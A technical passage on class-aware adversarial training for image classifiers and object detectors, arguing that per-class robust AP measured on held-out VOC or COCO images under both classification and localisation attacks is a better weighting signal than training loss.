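CODAT and ABSLD both measure how difficult a class is by its loss on the training images. This adds little computation because adversarial training calculates these losses anyway, but training losses can be misleading. Foxes would have counted as an easy class for the CIFAR-100 network that resisted attacks on them only in its training images. Zhao and colleagues found that, for every class, the difference between training and test loss was larger with class weights than with class temperatures.

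For a detector, a better signal would be robust AP for each class, measured by attacking labelled images held out from training. AP reflects false detections and the order of the scores, which the loss on matched boxes doesn't capture. Attacking a held-out tenth of the VOC training images with PGD-10 takes about as many forward and backward passes as one ordinary training epoch, so doing this every five or ten epochs would add little to the total computation.

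The attack has to be generated against the current detector, because images perturbed against an earlier version may no longer harm it. It should also target both classification and localisation. The MTD-trained detector's AP on cats is above the mean for all classes under the classification attack but well below it under the localisation attack. Feedback from the classification attack alone would lower the weight on cats, even though the detector needs to improve at localising them.

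AP is hardest to measure for the rarest classes. A tenth of the VOC training images would include only about 42 photographs with sheep, and a tenth of COCO's only about 20 hair driers. With so few objects, one or two confident mistakes can change AP by several points. Weights, limits or temperatures adjusted after every such change would mostly follow noise, so it would be better to average AP over several evaluations and change these settings slowly.
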